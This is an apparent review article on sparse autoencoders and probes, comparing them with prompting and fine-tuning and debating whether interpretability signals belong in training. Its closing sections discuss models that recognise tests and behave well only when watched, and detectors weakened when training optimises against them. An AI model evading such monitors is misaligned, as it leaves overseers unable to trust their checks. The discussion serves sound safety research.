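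Marks sees more promise in cases where nobody has data that isolates the fault. His example is a classifier of biographies that relied on gender. His team removed the SAE entries related to gender without using examples labelled for gender, which ordinary fine-tuning would have needed. Later work showed that deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought, but still believes interpretability could help with harder versions. Another participant doubted that such cases would arise often if developers put as much effort into creating data as they would into interpretability.

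Marks also excludes most probes from interpretability, because he counts a probe as an ordinary classifier if nobody examines the direction it has learned. By that definition, results where probes win count against interpretability. They still support methods that use activations, and a developer choosing a tool has little reason to care whether it is called interpretability.

### Choosing better entries for steering

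AxBench used automatic labels to choose SAE entries for steering, so a better way of choosing might raise the scores. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued this in *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features* (May 2025). Jørgensen and Hansen built on that paper in *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which presents a full method for matching entries to concepts.

They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag questions by topic. For each SAE entry, they used the share of a post's tokens on which the entry was active to predict the post's tags. They dropped tags that occurred fewer than 50 times and entries with a low "output score", Arad and colleagues' estimate of how well an entry will steer the model. They kept the 50 best pairs of entry and tag, steered Gemma-2-9B with each entry at layers 17 and 32, and scored the answers as in AxBench.

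In one example, a user asks how to say "good evening" in French. The model, steered with the entry for alcohol, gives the right translation and then warns against excessive drinking. The judge gave it 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5. In another example, a user asks for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, and the model, steered with the entry for China, describes Beijing. The judge gave it 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so its overall score was 0.

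For several forums, average scores were about the same as LoRA's in AxBench, where LoRA scored about 0.6 on the 9-billion-parameter model and SAEs scored below 0.2. Prompting still scored higher.

Jørgensen and Hansen also examined what caused the improvement. Wang, Hu and colleagues had reported in October 2025 that more interpretable entries tend to steer somewhat better, especially in very sparse SAEs, and AxBench had used less sparse SAEs. But in the new tests, sparsity made little difference and the output score helped only modestly. The improvement therefore more likely came from matching entries to human tags.

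The comparison with LoRA favours SAEs in several ways. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's scores from AxBench instead of training LoRA on the new concepts. The new concepts are simpler than AxBench's, and prompting scored higher on them, so LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested only pairs that their method had already ranked among the best, whereas a developer usually needs to steer towards a particular concept, whether or not the SAE has a good entry for it. The method also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with a different set of SAEs.

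They give another reason for the difference that does not match the AxBench paper. They say AxBench applied one steering strength to all features, whereas they chose a strength for each. Wu and colleagues report choosing the strength separately for every concept in AxBench.

Tuning alone still doesn't explain their result, because they held layer 17 and four of the forums out of it. The result is good evidence that AxBench underestimated well-chosen SAE entries, but weak evidence that SAEs can outperform fine-tuning.

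In the separate ratings, steering almost matched prompting on the presence of the concept. It still scored lower overall, mainly because its answers followed the instruction less well and were less fluent. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and therefore consider it less useful in production. They see more value in it for researchers who want to check what an entry represents.

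### Why results differ between tasks

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, October 2026) reviews 138 studies to find out why researchers disagree about the usefulness of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It concludes that their usefulness depends on the objective, the baseline, the information each method receives and the rest of the system around the SAE. Many published comparisons vary several of these at once.

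CLaS-Bench is a benchmark for making a model answer in a chosen language. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a direction computed from differences between mean activations scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while the same kind of direction computed from SAE codes scored 42.3. However, the two methods acted at different layers, and SAEs were available only for some layers, so these scores can't be used to determine how much of the gap comes from the SAE itself.

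In classification studies, the choice of baseline matters a great deal. Gallifant and colleagues (2025) found that SAE features beat ordinary activations, but their baseline used only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues had found that much of a similar advantage disappeared when they compared against a stronger probe. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that the difference in baselines may not explain the whole disagreement, since the two studies also chose features and trained classifiers differently.

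The measured benefit of an intervention can also depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. In one study of sentiment classification with Gemma-2-2B, the same intervention improved F1, a score that combines precision and recall, by 37.19 points with one prompt template and by 2.96 with another. The study does not establish why. A researcher who tried only one of these templates could have reported either a large improvement or almost none.

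Some methods also use information that a deployed system would lack. One recent technique fixes errors caused by irrelevant documents, but it uses the correct answer to find the right change to the SAE code. This shows that the answer can be changed through the SAE, but not that the model could correct itself.

Constantly amplifying an SAE feature for refusal, so that a model refuses harmful requests, can damage unrelated abilities. Later systems add a check for when to intervene, and some of them do better. The improvement may come from the check, which a developer could also add to a steering vector computed without an SAE.

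Lamsiyah and colleagues propose an experiment that would separate these causes. Researchers would combine several SAEs with the same feature-selection methods and controllers, then compare them with ordinary probes and steering vectors, giving every method equal labels and tuning. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat the explanations for the disagreement as hypotheses until someone runs this experiment.

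Their practical advice is close to DeepMind's conclusion. They recommend that a developer who knows what to detect start with a well-tuned probe, and that one who wants to control outputs try a direction taken straight from the activations before training an SAE. They find an SAE more compelling when people can reuse its dictionary across many questions or don't yet know what they are looking for.

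### Faults in SAEs and in the tests

Part of the difficulty is that a good score on the usual tests does not show that an SAE has found real features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data built from known features. In the February 2026 preprint, SAEs recovered only 9% of these features. The ICML version gives 7–9% for three of four leading designs, although their reconstructions captured about 71% of the variation in the data.

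These percentages do not carry over directly to language models, because recovery on artificial data depends heavily on the set-up. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite another experiment in which an SAE recovered 98.4% of the true features when it kept 20 active entries per input, but only 23.4% when it kept 50. In language models too, however, an SAE can reconstruct its input well without finding the features that produced it.

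Tests on real models also have faults. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on language models with random, untrained weights. In several settings, the SAEs' overall interpretability scores were similar to those for trained models, so researchers can't use those scores to tell whether an SAE has captured anything the model learned. Descriptions of single entries can also mislead, because a plausible description may fit several unrelated entries equally well.

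Steering seems to offer a firmer test because it changes the model's behaviour, but successful steering may not confirm what an entry represents. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that it would, while Lamsiyah and colleagues use a small example, adapted from earlier work by Makelov and colleagues, to show why it may not.

Suppose a model has three numbers per activation, and its output is the sum of the second and third. Input A produces the activation (2, 0, 1) and input B produces (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0. The third number accounts for the difference between the outputs. The first number also differs, but nothing later in the model uses it.

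Now a researcher takes the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 and copies A's component along it into B. The calculation is

h' = (0, 0, 0) + v(v·(2, 0, 1)) = (1, 1, 0)

The output for B rises from 0 to 1, the same as for A, so the experiment appears to have found the direction responsible even though it left the third number unchanged. It used information from the unused first number to change the second, which had been zero for both inputs. A developer could still use v to change the output, but someone looking for the cause of a fault would have found the wrong part of the model and might make the wrong repair.

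### Whether the gap is closing

The sequence of papers alone cannot establish the trend, because each paper uses different tasks and baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues tested it more directly by comparing eight SAE designs, published between October 2023 and December 2024, on the same model, Gemma-2-2B, and the same data sets. Newer designs did slightly better, but the improvement was not statistically significant and was much smaller than the variation in the results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team nevertheless says that some future form of SAE might prove useful.

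In AxBench, prompting's lead over SAEs at steering grew from 0.55 on the 2-billion-parameter model to 0.91 on the 9-billion one. The average score for prompting rose from 0.71 to 1.07, while that for SAEs stayed at about 0.16 to 0.17. Two model sizes are too few to establish a general rule, but developers train each new model to follow instructions better, which makes prompting a stronger competitor without any work on prompting itself.

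Jørgensen and Hansen's result is the best support for the readiness view. They used SAEs from Gemma Scope, the same 2024 release that Wu and colleagues had used, which means that much of the ability to steer was already there. The weakness was partly in how people chose and labelled the entries, which further work can fix. However, their method needs a lot of labelled text, and a developer who has labelled examples can use LoRA or ReFT-r1 instead.

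No comparison that has published scores covers a leading commercial model, and nobody has repeated AxBench on the same concepts with newer SAEs and newly tuned baselines. SAEs might do better in such tests. So far, on concepts that suit them, their steering performance has moved closer to that of fine-tuning but not to that of prompting. There is no clear sign that they are catching up with probes at detecting a known property.

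In AxBench, plain probes detected concepts slightly better than a prompted LLM judge (0.940 against 0.929), and they take far less compute to run. If developers still leave probes out of training, poor detection is unlikely to be the main reason.

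## Experiments that use internal signals in training

A probe that detects a property well in a finished model may be of no use for training the next one. The most direct evidence on whether interpretability will become a standard training tool comes from experiments that use a model's internal signals in training and compare the result with ordinary training. Since 2025, researchers have introduced these signals through the reward, the loss and the training data. Goodfire and Alibaba ran most of the detailed tests, on open models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters.

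### Probes as a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer. Checking a long factual answer, such as a biography, takes a person or a language model with web search, which is slow and expensive over a whole training run. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) tested whether probes could replace most of that checking. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter open model from Google, to make fewer false claims in such answers.

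The researchers used about 20,000 questions on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemma answered the questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's commercial models, marked every checkable claim in the answers, searched the web, and labelled each claim as supported or hallucinated. The team used these labels to train two probes, one to find where claims begin and end and one to estimate the probability that a claim is hallucinated. The second probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out data. Both probes combine activations from many tokens, because a claim's truth depends on its context.

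When the estimated probability passes 0.7, the system shows Gemma its own claim and asks the model to maintain, retract or correct it. To retract the claim, Gemma has to identify it as the doubtful one and admit uncertainty, and a correction also requires a true replacement. In one of the team's hand-picked examples, the model credited the baseball player Babe Ruth with 12 World Series titles, then corrected the number to seven.

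Two more probes, also trained on Gemini's labels, grade these responses. One handles retractions and the other corrections. The reward is

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

The original Gemma reads the text and scores its legibility and relevance. These scores are multiplied by the probe score, so a garbled correction gets a low reward even if its probe score is high. In examples from Prasad and colleagues, the probe gave 0.94 to a successful correction and 0.003 to a failed one. But it gave 0.785 to another failed correction, so training will sometimes reinforce a mistake. Retractions are easier to learn than corrections, so the team had to add a constraint that kept corrections at about 60% of the combined total.

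During training, a frozen copy of the original Gemma processes the text that the learning model writes, and the reward probes read the copy's activations rather than the learning model's. Training can therefore raise the reward only by changing what the model writes. The team ran reinforcement learning for 360 steps with otherwise standard methods.

### How much of the gain needs the probes at run time

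On 999 held-out questions, the full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma. The full system includes the probes. They scan each answer as the model writes it, the model drafts 32 responses to each doubtful claim, and the system inserts the one that scores best after a majority vote on whether to retract or correct. Prasad and colleagues divide the fall into three parts:

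| Source of the improvement | Fall in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims without any help | 10% |
| Retractions and corrections in the text make later claims more accurate | 35% |
| Retractions and corrections repair the claims they address | 13% |

Without any reinforcement learning, the original Gemma also hallucinated about 31% less when it ran with the same monitoring probes and inserted its own corrections. For every 100 hallucinations from the original model alone, the trained model alone would produce about 90, the original model with probes about 69, and the trained model with probes 42.

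A company that wanted only better weights would therefore get just the 10% improvement. To get the rest, it would have to run probes on every answer and let the system interrupt the text. Goodfire acknowledges in *Features as Rewards*, its summary for a wider audience, that some of the largest component of the improvement comes simply from inserting the corrections into the answer. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for using probes in training than its headline figure suggests, though it is good evidence for using them at run time.

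The probes also miss many errors. They caught 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and 85% of the claims they flagged were hallucinated. Of the hallucinations they caught, the model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%. The model therefore corrected about 12 of every 100 hallucinations and properly retracted about 20.

### The saving and the missing comparison

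Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818. Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, or about 90 times as much. Goodfire gives a total of roughly $2,500 for about 360 steps, which does not match the paper's figure, but the saving is large either way. The saving seems to leave out the cost of using Gemini to label the probes' training data, but that is a one-off expense, so it matters less in longer training runs.

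Gemini with web search is an expensive judge, however. A developer who has paid for its labels could also use them to fine-tune a small language model as a reward model, which is the usual approach in preference training. Prasad and colleagues argue that such a model can more easily learn the wrong pattern from limited data than a simple probe can. This is plausible, but their main results do not directly compare the two.

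The low-compute judge that the team tested was the original Gemma, which rated its own responses from 1 to 10. The team drew 256 responses to each hallucination and used either the probes or Gemma's ratings to select among them. Selecting with the probes succeeded almost 15 percentage points more often. This suggests that Gemma's activations contain information about its errors that its ratings don't reflect, but it does not show that probes would beat a judge trained for the task.

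The model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer after training, against 63.6 before, so its 10% improvement did not come from saying less. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2, while nine other benchmark scores changed by a point or less. Gemini compared 1,000 pairs of answers on qualities such as completeness and clarity, and picked the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. In rare cases, repeated or severe corrections caused the rest of an answer to degenerate.

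Gemini also judged the final results, using the same prompts and search tools that had produced the probes' labels. If it consistently mistakes some kind of true claim for a false one, the probes will learn that mistake, and it will appear as progress in the evaluation. The team checked many labels by hand to reduce this risk, but the result still comes from one model and a company that sells interpretability tools. An independent replication with a trained judge as the baseline would make the result much stronger.

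### An SAE inside the reward model

Goodfire's reward comes from probes, which don't need a dictionary of features. A team led from the University of Science and Technology of China instead built an SAE into the reward model, to help people see why an answer received its score (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025, *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*).

They cut a Llama-3 model off at its middle layer and trained an SAE on the activations there, using only the last token of each sentence. They then attached the SAE's encoder to the shortened model, with one weight for each dictionary entry. The reward for an answer is

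r = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …

where fᵢ is the strength of entry i at the answer's last token and wᵢ is its weight. Most entries are inactive, so a person can list the few that produced a score and change a weight that seems wrong. The team kept the encoder fixed and trained the rest on about 80,000 pairs of answers with known preferences.

The version with about four billion parameters scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model gives the best of several answers the highest score. Skywork-Llama-8B, an ordinary reward model almost twice the size, scored 71.8, and GPT-4.1 scored 72.3. Replacing the trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4. Two smaller versions scored 62.5 and 64.2, below every open model they were compared with.

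A simpler design would skip the SAE and train an ordinary set of weights directly on the shortened model's activations, using the same pairs. The published comparisons do not include this design, so they do not show whether the SAE improves the reward or merely does little harm.

The labels on the entries are also imprecise. An entry labelled as being about ethical considerations responded to "Never ask for sensitive information via email", but also to a polite closing line that invites further questions. Raising its weight to encourage ethical answers might also encourage polite endings. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE's entries are not guaranteed to match the concepts people want.

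The experiments tested the reward model only on fixed sets of answers and did not use it to train a language model. Reinforcement learning searches for answers that score well, including bad answers that the reward model overrates, so a good benchmark score does not establish that the reward model would work well in training. An interpretable reward could help a developer find such errors, but it would take a training run to show this.

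### A penalty for switching language

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models with SAE signals. *Qwen-Scope*, their technical report on Alibaba's SAE toolkit, describes a method for preventing a model from slipping into the wrong language, such as putting Chinese words in an English answer. Fewer than 1% of responses in their tests had this fault. Supervised fine-tuning addresses it only indirectly, because it trains the model on good answers but not against bad ones.

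The team identified the SAE entries for Chinese by choosing those whose mean activation was much higher on Chinese text than on other languages. The values of these entries rose over several tokens before the model switched to Chinese. Subtracting an entry's direction from the activation just before the switch made switching less common, while subtracting the direction for an unrelated language had almost no effect.

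Subtracting the direction at run time would require an intervention at every token. The team instead added a term to the training loss:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × sum of ReLU(a − m)

Here, *a* is the encoder's value for a Chinese entry before the SAE discards the weak entries, *m* is the entry's average value on text in the language being trained, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. If an entry averages 0.2 on English text and reaches 0.9 at a token in an English training example, that token adds 0.7 to the sum. A value of 0.1 would add nothing. The team did not apply the penalty to Chinese text, since a model should use Chinese there.

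They compared the method with plain fine-tuning and two alternatives. One adds GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. The report calls the other "SFT+Penalty" without describing how it works. These are the percentages of responses with an unwanted switch after training on the larger of two data sets, which had 210,000 examples:

| Model and unwanted language | Fine-tuning | With GRPO | With penalty | With SAE term |
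|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Chinese | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Russian | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Korean | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B, Russian | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B, Korean | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

The SAE term gave the lowest rate in every row, but its lead was often much smaller on the larger model. For Chinese, it produced 31 fewer switches per 10,000 responses than the next best method on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but only four fewer on the 8-billion-parameter model. For Korean, the lead on the larger model was 15 per 10,000. With the smaller training set, GRPO had a slightly lower rate for Russian on the larger model, at 0.06% compared with 0.07% for the SAE term. The table gives no margins of error, and at rates this low a few responses could change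 the order.

The side effects were mixed. On the larger model, the SAE term lowered the MMLU score from 52.2 to 50.1 and the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 42.5 to 39.6, but raised a coding score from 95.9 to 98.3. Both alternatives also lowered the MMLU score by more than a point.

Language switching is much easier to check than truth. A simple program can find Chinese characters in an English answer, so a developer can filter such answers out, reject them during reinforcement learning or block the characters at run time. If a developer wants an internal penalty, a direction computed from mean activations in each language might work in place of an SAE entry. Such directions were better than SAE-based ones at changing a model's language in CLaS-Bench, although the comparison used different layers. Deng and colleagues do not compare their penalty with one based on such directions.

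### Steering a model into bad examples

The same team used an SAE in reinforcement learning to stop models from repeating themselves endlessly. Models rarely do this during training, so there are few examples to penalize.

The team first tried to steer the model towards better answers and reward those. This failed because steering could not supply correct multi-step reasoning. It also made the text less fluent, and the model might have learned to imitate that. They had more success steering towards bad answers. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, all but one of them normally. In the remaining answer, the system adds the direction for repetition at every token, which is meant to make the model repeat itself. The training algorithm compares rewards within the group and makes poor answers less likely, so loss of fluency in the steered answer does no harm.

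The researchers tested this on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 30 billion parameters, measuring endless repetition on about 10,000 held-out prompts. At all three sizes, repetition fell much faster and further than with ordinary reinforcement learning, which reduced it only modestly. Scores on MGSM, a multilingual mathematics test, rose by 2.3 to 5.8 points, compared with changes of −0.3 to 1.1 points under ordinary reinforcement learning. Scores on an instruction-following test fell by 0.7 to 2.1 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning also lowered those scores on the two smaller models.

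A penalty like the one for language switching would not have suited endless repetition, because the entries for it were also active when a user asked the model to repeat a question or when the model copied out the options of a multiple-choice test. Penalising those entries would also have discouraged useful repetition. An accurate label for an entry is therefore not enough, because the same entry can take part in both good and bad behaviour.

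*Qwen-Scope* compares the method only with reinforcement learning that lacks the extra bad examples. Much of the benefit might come from having such examples, however they are made. A short program could make them without an SAE by repeating one paragraph of a normal answer until the text reaches the length limit. Steered answers may work better because the model writes them, so they may look more like its real failures. Comparing the two kinds of examples would show whether the SAE helps enough to justify the extra work.

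These experiments reach the second rung of the ladder. The researchers work on the Qwen models and had access to Alibaba's own pretraining data, so they could easily take the methods further. But the training runs they describe are trials, and neither the technical report nor Alibaba's announcement names a released model that went through them.

### Writing data for missing features

Developers can also use an SAE to decide what to put in the training data, without changing the reward or loss. Qwen-Scope did this to teach Qwen3-8B which requests to refuse.

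One team ran a sample of existing safety data through a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with about 65,000 features. A language model read the descriptions of the features and picked out those relevant to safety. Some of these never activated on the sample, which suggested that the data lacked the corresponding kinds of request. The team had a language model write new requests from the descriptions of these inactive features, and kept a request only if it activated the intended feature. The new data covered 99.74% of the target features.

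The team then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures, each combined with the same 50,000 general examples:

| Safety data | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Safety accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 existing examples | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 new without SAE guidance | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 new with SAE guidance | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
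| 40,000 existing examples | 16.5% | 43.0% | 70.25% |
| 120,000 existing examples | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

The baseline here is a good one because the second and third rows use the same number of new examples and differ in how the team chose them. SAE guidance raised accuracy by almost six points, all of it from refusing fewer harmless requests. A developer might well want this, since fewer needless refusals make a product more useful. But harmful requests succeeded slightly more often, at 24% compared with 20%, so the method did not make the model harder to misuse.

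Alibaba Cloud advertises a roughly 15-fold improvement in data efficiency. This figure matches the ratio of 120,000 examples to 8,000, two amounts that gave similar accuracy. But accuracy did not rise steadily with the amount of existing data; it was lower with 40,000 examples than with 8,000. This suggests that chance or the data mixture matters a lot, so the ratio could be quite different in another experiment.

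A cheaper way to fill the gaps would be to ask a language model for a long list of unusual harmful and harmless requests, remove near-duplicates, and write examples of the kinds missing from the existing data. The new examples in the second row did not come from such a systematic search. The result shows that looking for gaps helps, but until someone tests this alternative, we won't know whether the search has to use a model's activations.

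### Choosing answers by their gradients

During reinforcement learning, the model writes much of its own training data, and some of it may teach bad habits. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, filter it without any dictionary of features. They compute a gradient for each answer and compare it with the average gradient on a set of human-preferred worked solutions:

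score of an answer = (gradient of the answer)·(gradient on the preferred solutions)

A positive score means that learning from the answer should also make the preferred solutions more likely. The method drops answers with negative scores and weights each remaining answer by its score divided by the average of the remaining scores. If three answers score 3, 1 and −2, it drops the last and weights the others by 1.5 and 0.5.

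The researchers, two of them at Northwestern University, tested the method on five models. Compared with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, it raised exact-match scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 5.7 to 12.6 points. The gain was only 1.7 to 4.2 points when each model answered several times and the majority answer was scored. Part of the improvement may come from the preferred solutions, which ordinary PPO does not use during its updates.

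The method identifies which answers to drop but gives no human-readable reason. A developer who only wants a model that is better at mathematics may not need one. Shu and colleagues' method is therefore a useful baseline for selecting training examples with SAEs. To improve on it, an SAE would have to choose better examples or reveal something that changes what the developer does next.

### Selecting what an example teaches

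Thomas McGrath of Goodfire proposes splitting the gradient into labelled SAE entries and letting the developer choose which changes to allow. If an answer teaches one good thing and one bad thing, this method would separate them, whereas a filter has to keep or drop the entire answer.

In his example of mathematics solved in pirate speech, projecting out the pirate direction, or deleting it from the gradient, did not work. A small calculation shows why. Let a be the change along the direction labelled "pirate speech", and let b be a change along another direction that later layers can also turn into pirate speech. The training text calls for a total change of 1, so the loss is

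½(1 − a − b)²

Ordinary training starts with a and b at zero and raises both to 0.5. If the developer deletes a's part of every gradient, a stays at zero but b rises to 1. In both cases, the loss reaches zero and the model talks like a pirate. A developer who checked only the labelled direction after deleting a's gradient would see no change and think the block had worked.

Preventative steering avoids this by removing the reason to learn the style. It is the method from Lambert's textbook that adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning. In the example, the developer adds 1 along the pirate direction while training, and the loss becomes

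½(1 − (1 + a) − b)²

This is already zero when a and b are zero, so training leaves both at zero. When the developer removes the vector after training, the pirate speech disappears. In a real model the match will be less exact. A vector that is too weak leaves some of the style for the model to learn, and one that also contains something useful may stop the model from learning that too.

McGrath says this method influenced his team, as did concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025. Concept ablation removes a concept's direction from the model's activations during fine-tuning. It would fail in the pirate example for the same reason as projection, because the model cannot reproduce the text without learning the style in some form. It is better suited to data that a model can fit in two ways. For example, a classifier trained on Marks's biographies could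 rely on gender or on what people say about their work, and removing gender would leave the second option.

Simpler methods could do much of this. A developer could put an instruction to talk like a pirate before every training example and remove it after training. Like preventative steering, the instruction would prompt the style during training, so the weights may need to change less to produce it. McGrath concedes that other methods could fix the pirate example, but replies that his approach would need no additional data and could work on each example inside the training loop. There, a language model with a set of written principles would select what to keep.

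The stronger argument for the decomposition is that it can reveal effects nobody was looking for. In the pirate text, it showed that training would also strengthen an encouraging tone and phrases beginning with "So". A developer can rewrite data to remove a fault only after noticing it, and few would have thought to check for these. McGrath links this to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. If the decomposition could predict such effects before training, it would do something that prompts and rewritten data do not. McGrath does not test whether it can, and he says that current techniques can shape only relatively simple behaviours.

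## The case for keeping interpretability out of training

Some researchers want developers to use interpretability tools only for checking models, not for training them. When a detector's readings feed into a loss or a reward, training pushes the model towards good readings, so a good reading becomes weaker evidence that the model is sound. If the leading companies follow this advice, interpretability tools might never become a standard part of training, even if they become reliable.

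### Interpretability as a test set

A test set is a collection of examples that developers keep out of training and use to measure the finished model. If the examples leak into training, a model can score well on the test and badly on new cases. Amodei applies the same idea to safety. RLHF and similar methods teach a model to behave well, but they might also teach it to appear well behaved without being so. He wants interpretability to serve as a check uncontaminated by training.

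Amodei concludes from this that developers of production models should not train directly on interpretability outputs or consult the tools too often during one production run. Each time staff change the training in response to a reading, a little information about the test passes into the training, though he expects this to happen much more slowly than it would if they trained on the outputs directly.

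A small calculation shows how repeated use weakens a test. Suppose a scan passes a faulty model 20% of the time by chance. A developer scans a model, finds the fault, changes the data, trains a new version and scans again, but none of the changes removes the fault. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of five faulty versions passes is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

A developer who releases the first version to pass the scan therefore has about a two-in-three chance of releasing a faulty model within five attempts, even without training on the scan. If a reward were built on the same detector, the detector would run far more often, on every answer in the training run.

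The second rule is in tension with Amodei's comparison to an MRI scanner, because treating a fault and scanning again uses the test repeatedly. He does not say how many scans would be too many.

Experiments have shown that detectors can become less reliable when developers optimise a model against them. An independent check also matters more if other tests are getting weaker. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) warns that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and adapt their behaviour, which undermines tests based only on outputs.

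### The dispute over Goodfire's programme

Critics of training on internals often cite a rule from Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* (March 2025). Under this rule, developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the process that produced it or the techniques people use to analyse that process. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, made the same argument in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

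Goodfire's essay on intentional design revived the argument in February 2026. Neel Nanda answered the critics that month in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He was also defending his own research on such methods, which includes concept ablation fine-tuning.

Nanda's main argument is that a model's internals may reveal things that its outputs do not, such as whether it did something for the right reasons or behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. He also thinks critics apply a double standard. All training optimises some stand-in for what the developer wants, and he sees no fundamental reason to accept outputs as a stand-in but forbid internals. Whether internals are an acceptable stand-in depends on facts that nobody has yet established. For example, Nanda doesn't know whether a new probe would work on a model trained against an old one,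 or whether training on internals can do anything that existing methods can't.

A critic replied in the comments that a developer who trains on outputs can still examine the model's written reasoning and its activations, while one who trains on activations and then sees no bad signs has nothing deeper to examine. Nanda answered that "internals" covers many tools and that spoiling one might leave others intact, though he allowed that all of them might be fragile.

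Nanda also questions how much developers can rely on current interpretability tools. He does not trust any existing lie detector, and he describes Anthropic's use of interpretability in its system cards as "experimental and non-load-bearing". If he is right, developers who keep these tools out of training today are protecting a check on models that they hope will become reliable later.

Another reason companies may not use interpretability in training, according to Nanda, is that internal signals are hard to add to the highly optimised training software at leading companies. He expects them to do it only for major gains and with serious political will. Others in the discussion disagreed, with one estimating that the change would take a few days at most and another pointing out that an ordinary reward model is already much like a probe on a model's last layer. Nanda conceded that adding a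 probe's score to a reward would be easier than he had implied, but still expected companies to resist the extra complexity without a significant gain. The readiness view expects obstacles of this kind to shrink.

The critics also feared that Goodfire would sell the largest AI companies help with training on internals. Nanda thought this was a poor business plan, because there are only about five such companies and each could redo the research itself. He doubted that one would pay more than about $25 million. Five sales at that price would bring in $125 million, a tenth of Goodfire's $1.25 billion valuation, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, a podcast interview with McGrath and Daniel Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer. One critic still didn't understand where else the profits would come from. Nanda suggested that companies fine-tuning open models would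 be better customers, since they have less expertise and more specialised needs. Restraint at the leading developers would not stop those companies from using the technique.

*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, by Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, takes a narrower position. Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz that the straightforward version of this training is almost certainly a very bad idea for language models. He makes an exception for a future in which researchers understand a model so well that no problematic thoughts could go undetected, which he calls a long shot.

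Byrnes defends a different design, based on the human brain. People feel distress when they believe that a distant friend is suffering, so he infers that the brain's reward system responds to the contents of the brain's own beliefs. In his account, the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them differently, so reward changes what a person wants without directly changing the beliefs it depends on. Language models have no such separation. A commenter suggested imposing one by applying the reward's updates only to the weights responsible for desires, but added that nobody knows whether such weights exist. Byrnes later added a note that the separation removes only the direct pressure on the detector. He thinks the design is worth studying but is not confident that it would work.

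*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (March 2026) is more optimistic about language models. The essay warns of several ways to ruin interpretability tools, but argues that the most promising route to aligned models will probably involve training on interpretability. It also argues that current methods only define which outputs count as good.

### Separate tools for training and testing

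McGrath accepts that training on interpretability could compromise it as a check. In Goodfire's essay, he suggests using one set of techniques to train a model and another to test it. A training tool has to use little compute, whereas a thorough test before release happens only once and can use much slower methods. He would use SAEs and similar tools in training and reserve two others for testing: activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations, and AI agents that investigate a model over a long period.

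Whether a developer can train against one tool and check the model with another depends on how many of the same faults both tools miss. Suppose a model has 100 faults, and tools A and B each detect 90 of them. In the best case, training against A removes all 90 that it detects and leaves ten. If B's misses are unrelated to A's, B will find about nine of those ten. If B misses the same faults as A, it will find none, and the developer will see a clean result from a tool that detected 90% of the faults before training. B's detection rate before training is the same in both cases, so the developer has to test B on the faults that A misses.

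McGrath acknowledges this problem in a footnote, where he concedes that the most successful tools so far all rely on the same assumption about how models represent things. They could all miss something that a model represents in a way that violates the assumption, so a second SAE would be a weak check on a model trained with the first. He is more hopeful about activation oracles because they can capture a wider range of representations. But an oracle is itself a language model, so someone has to check its answers.

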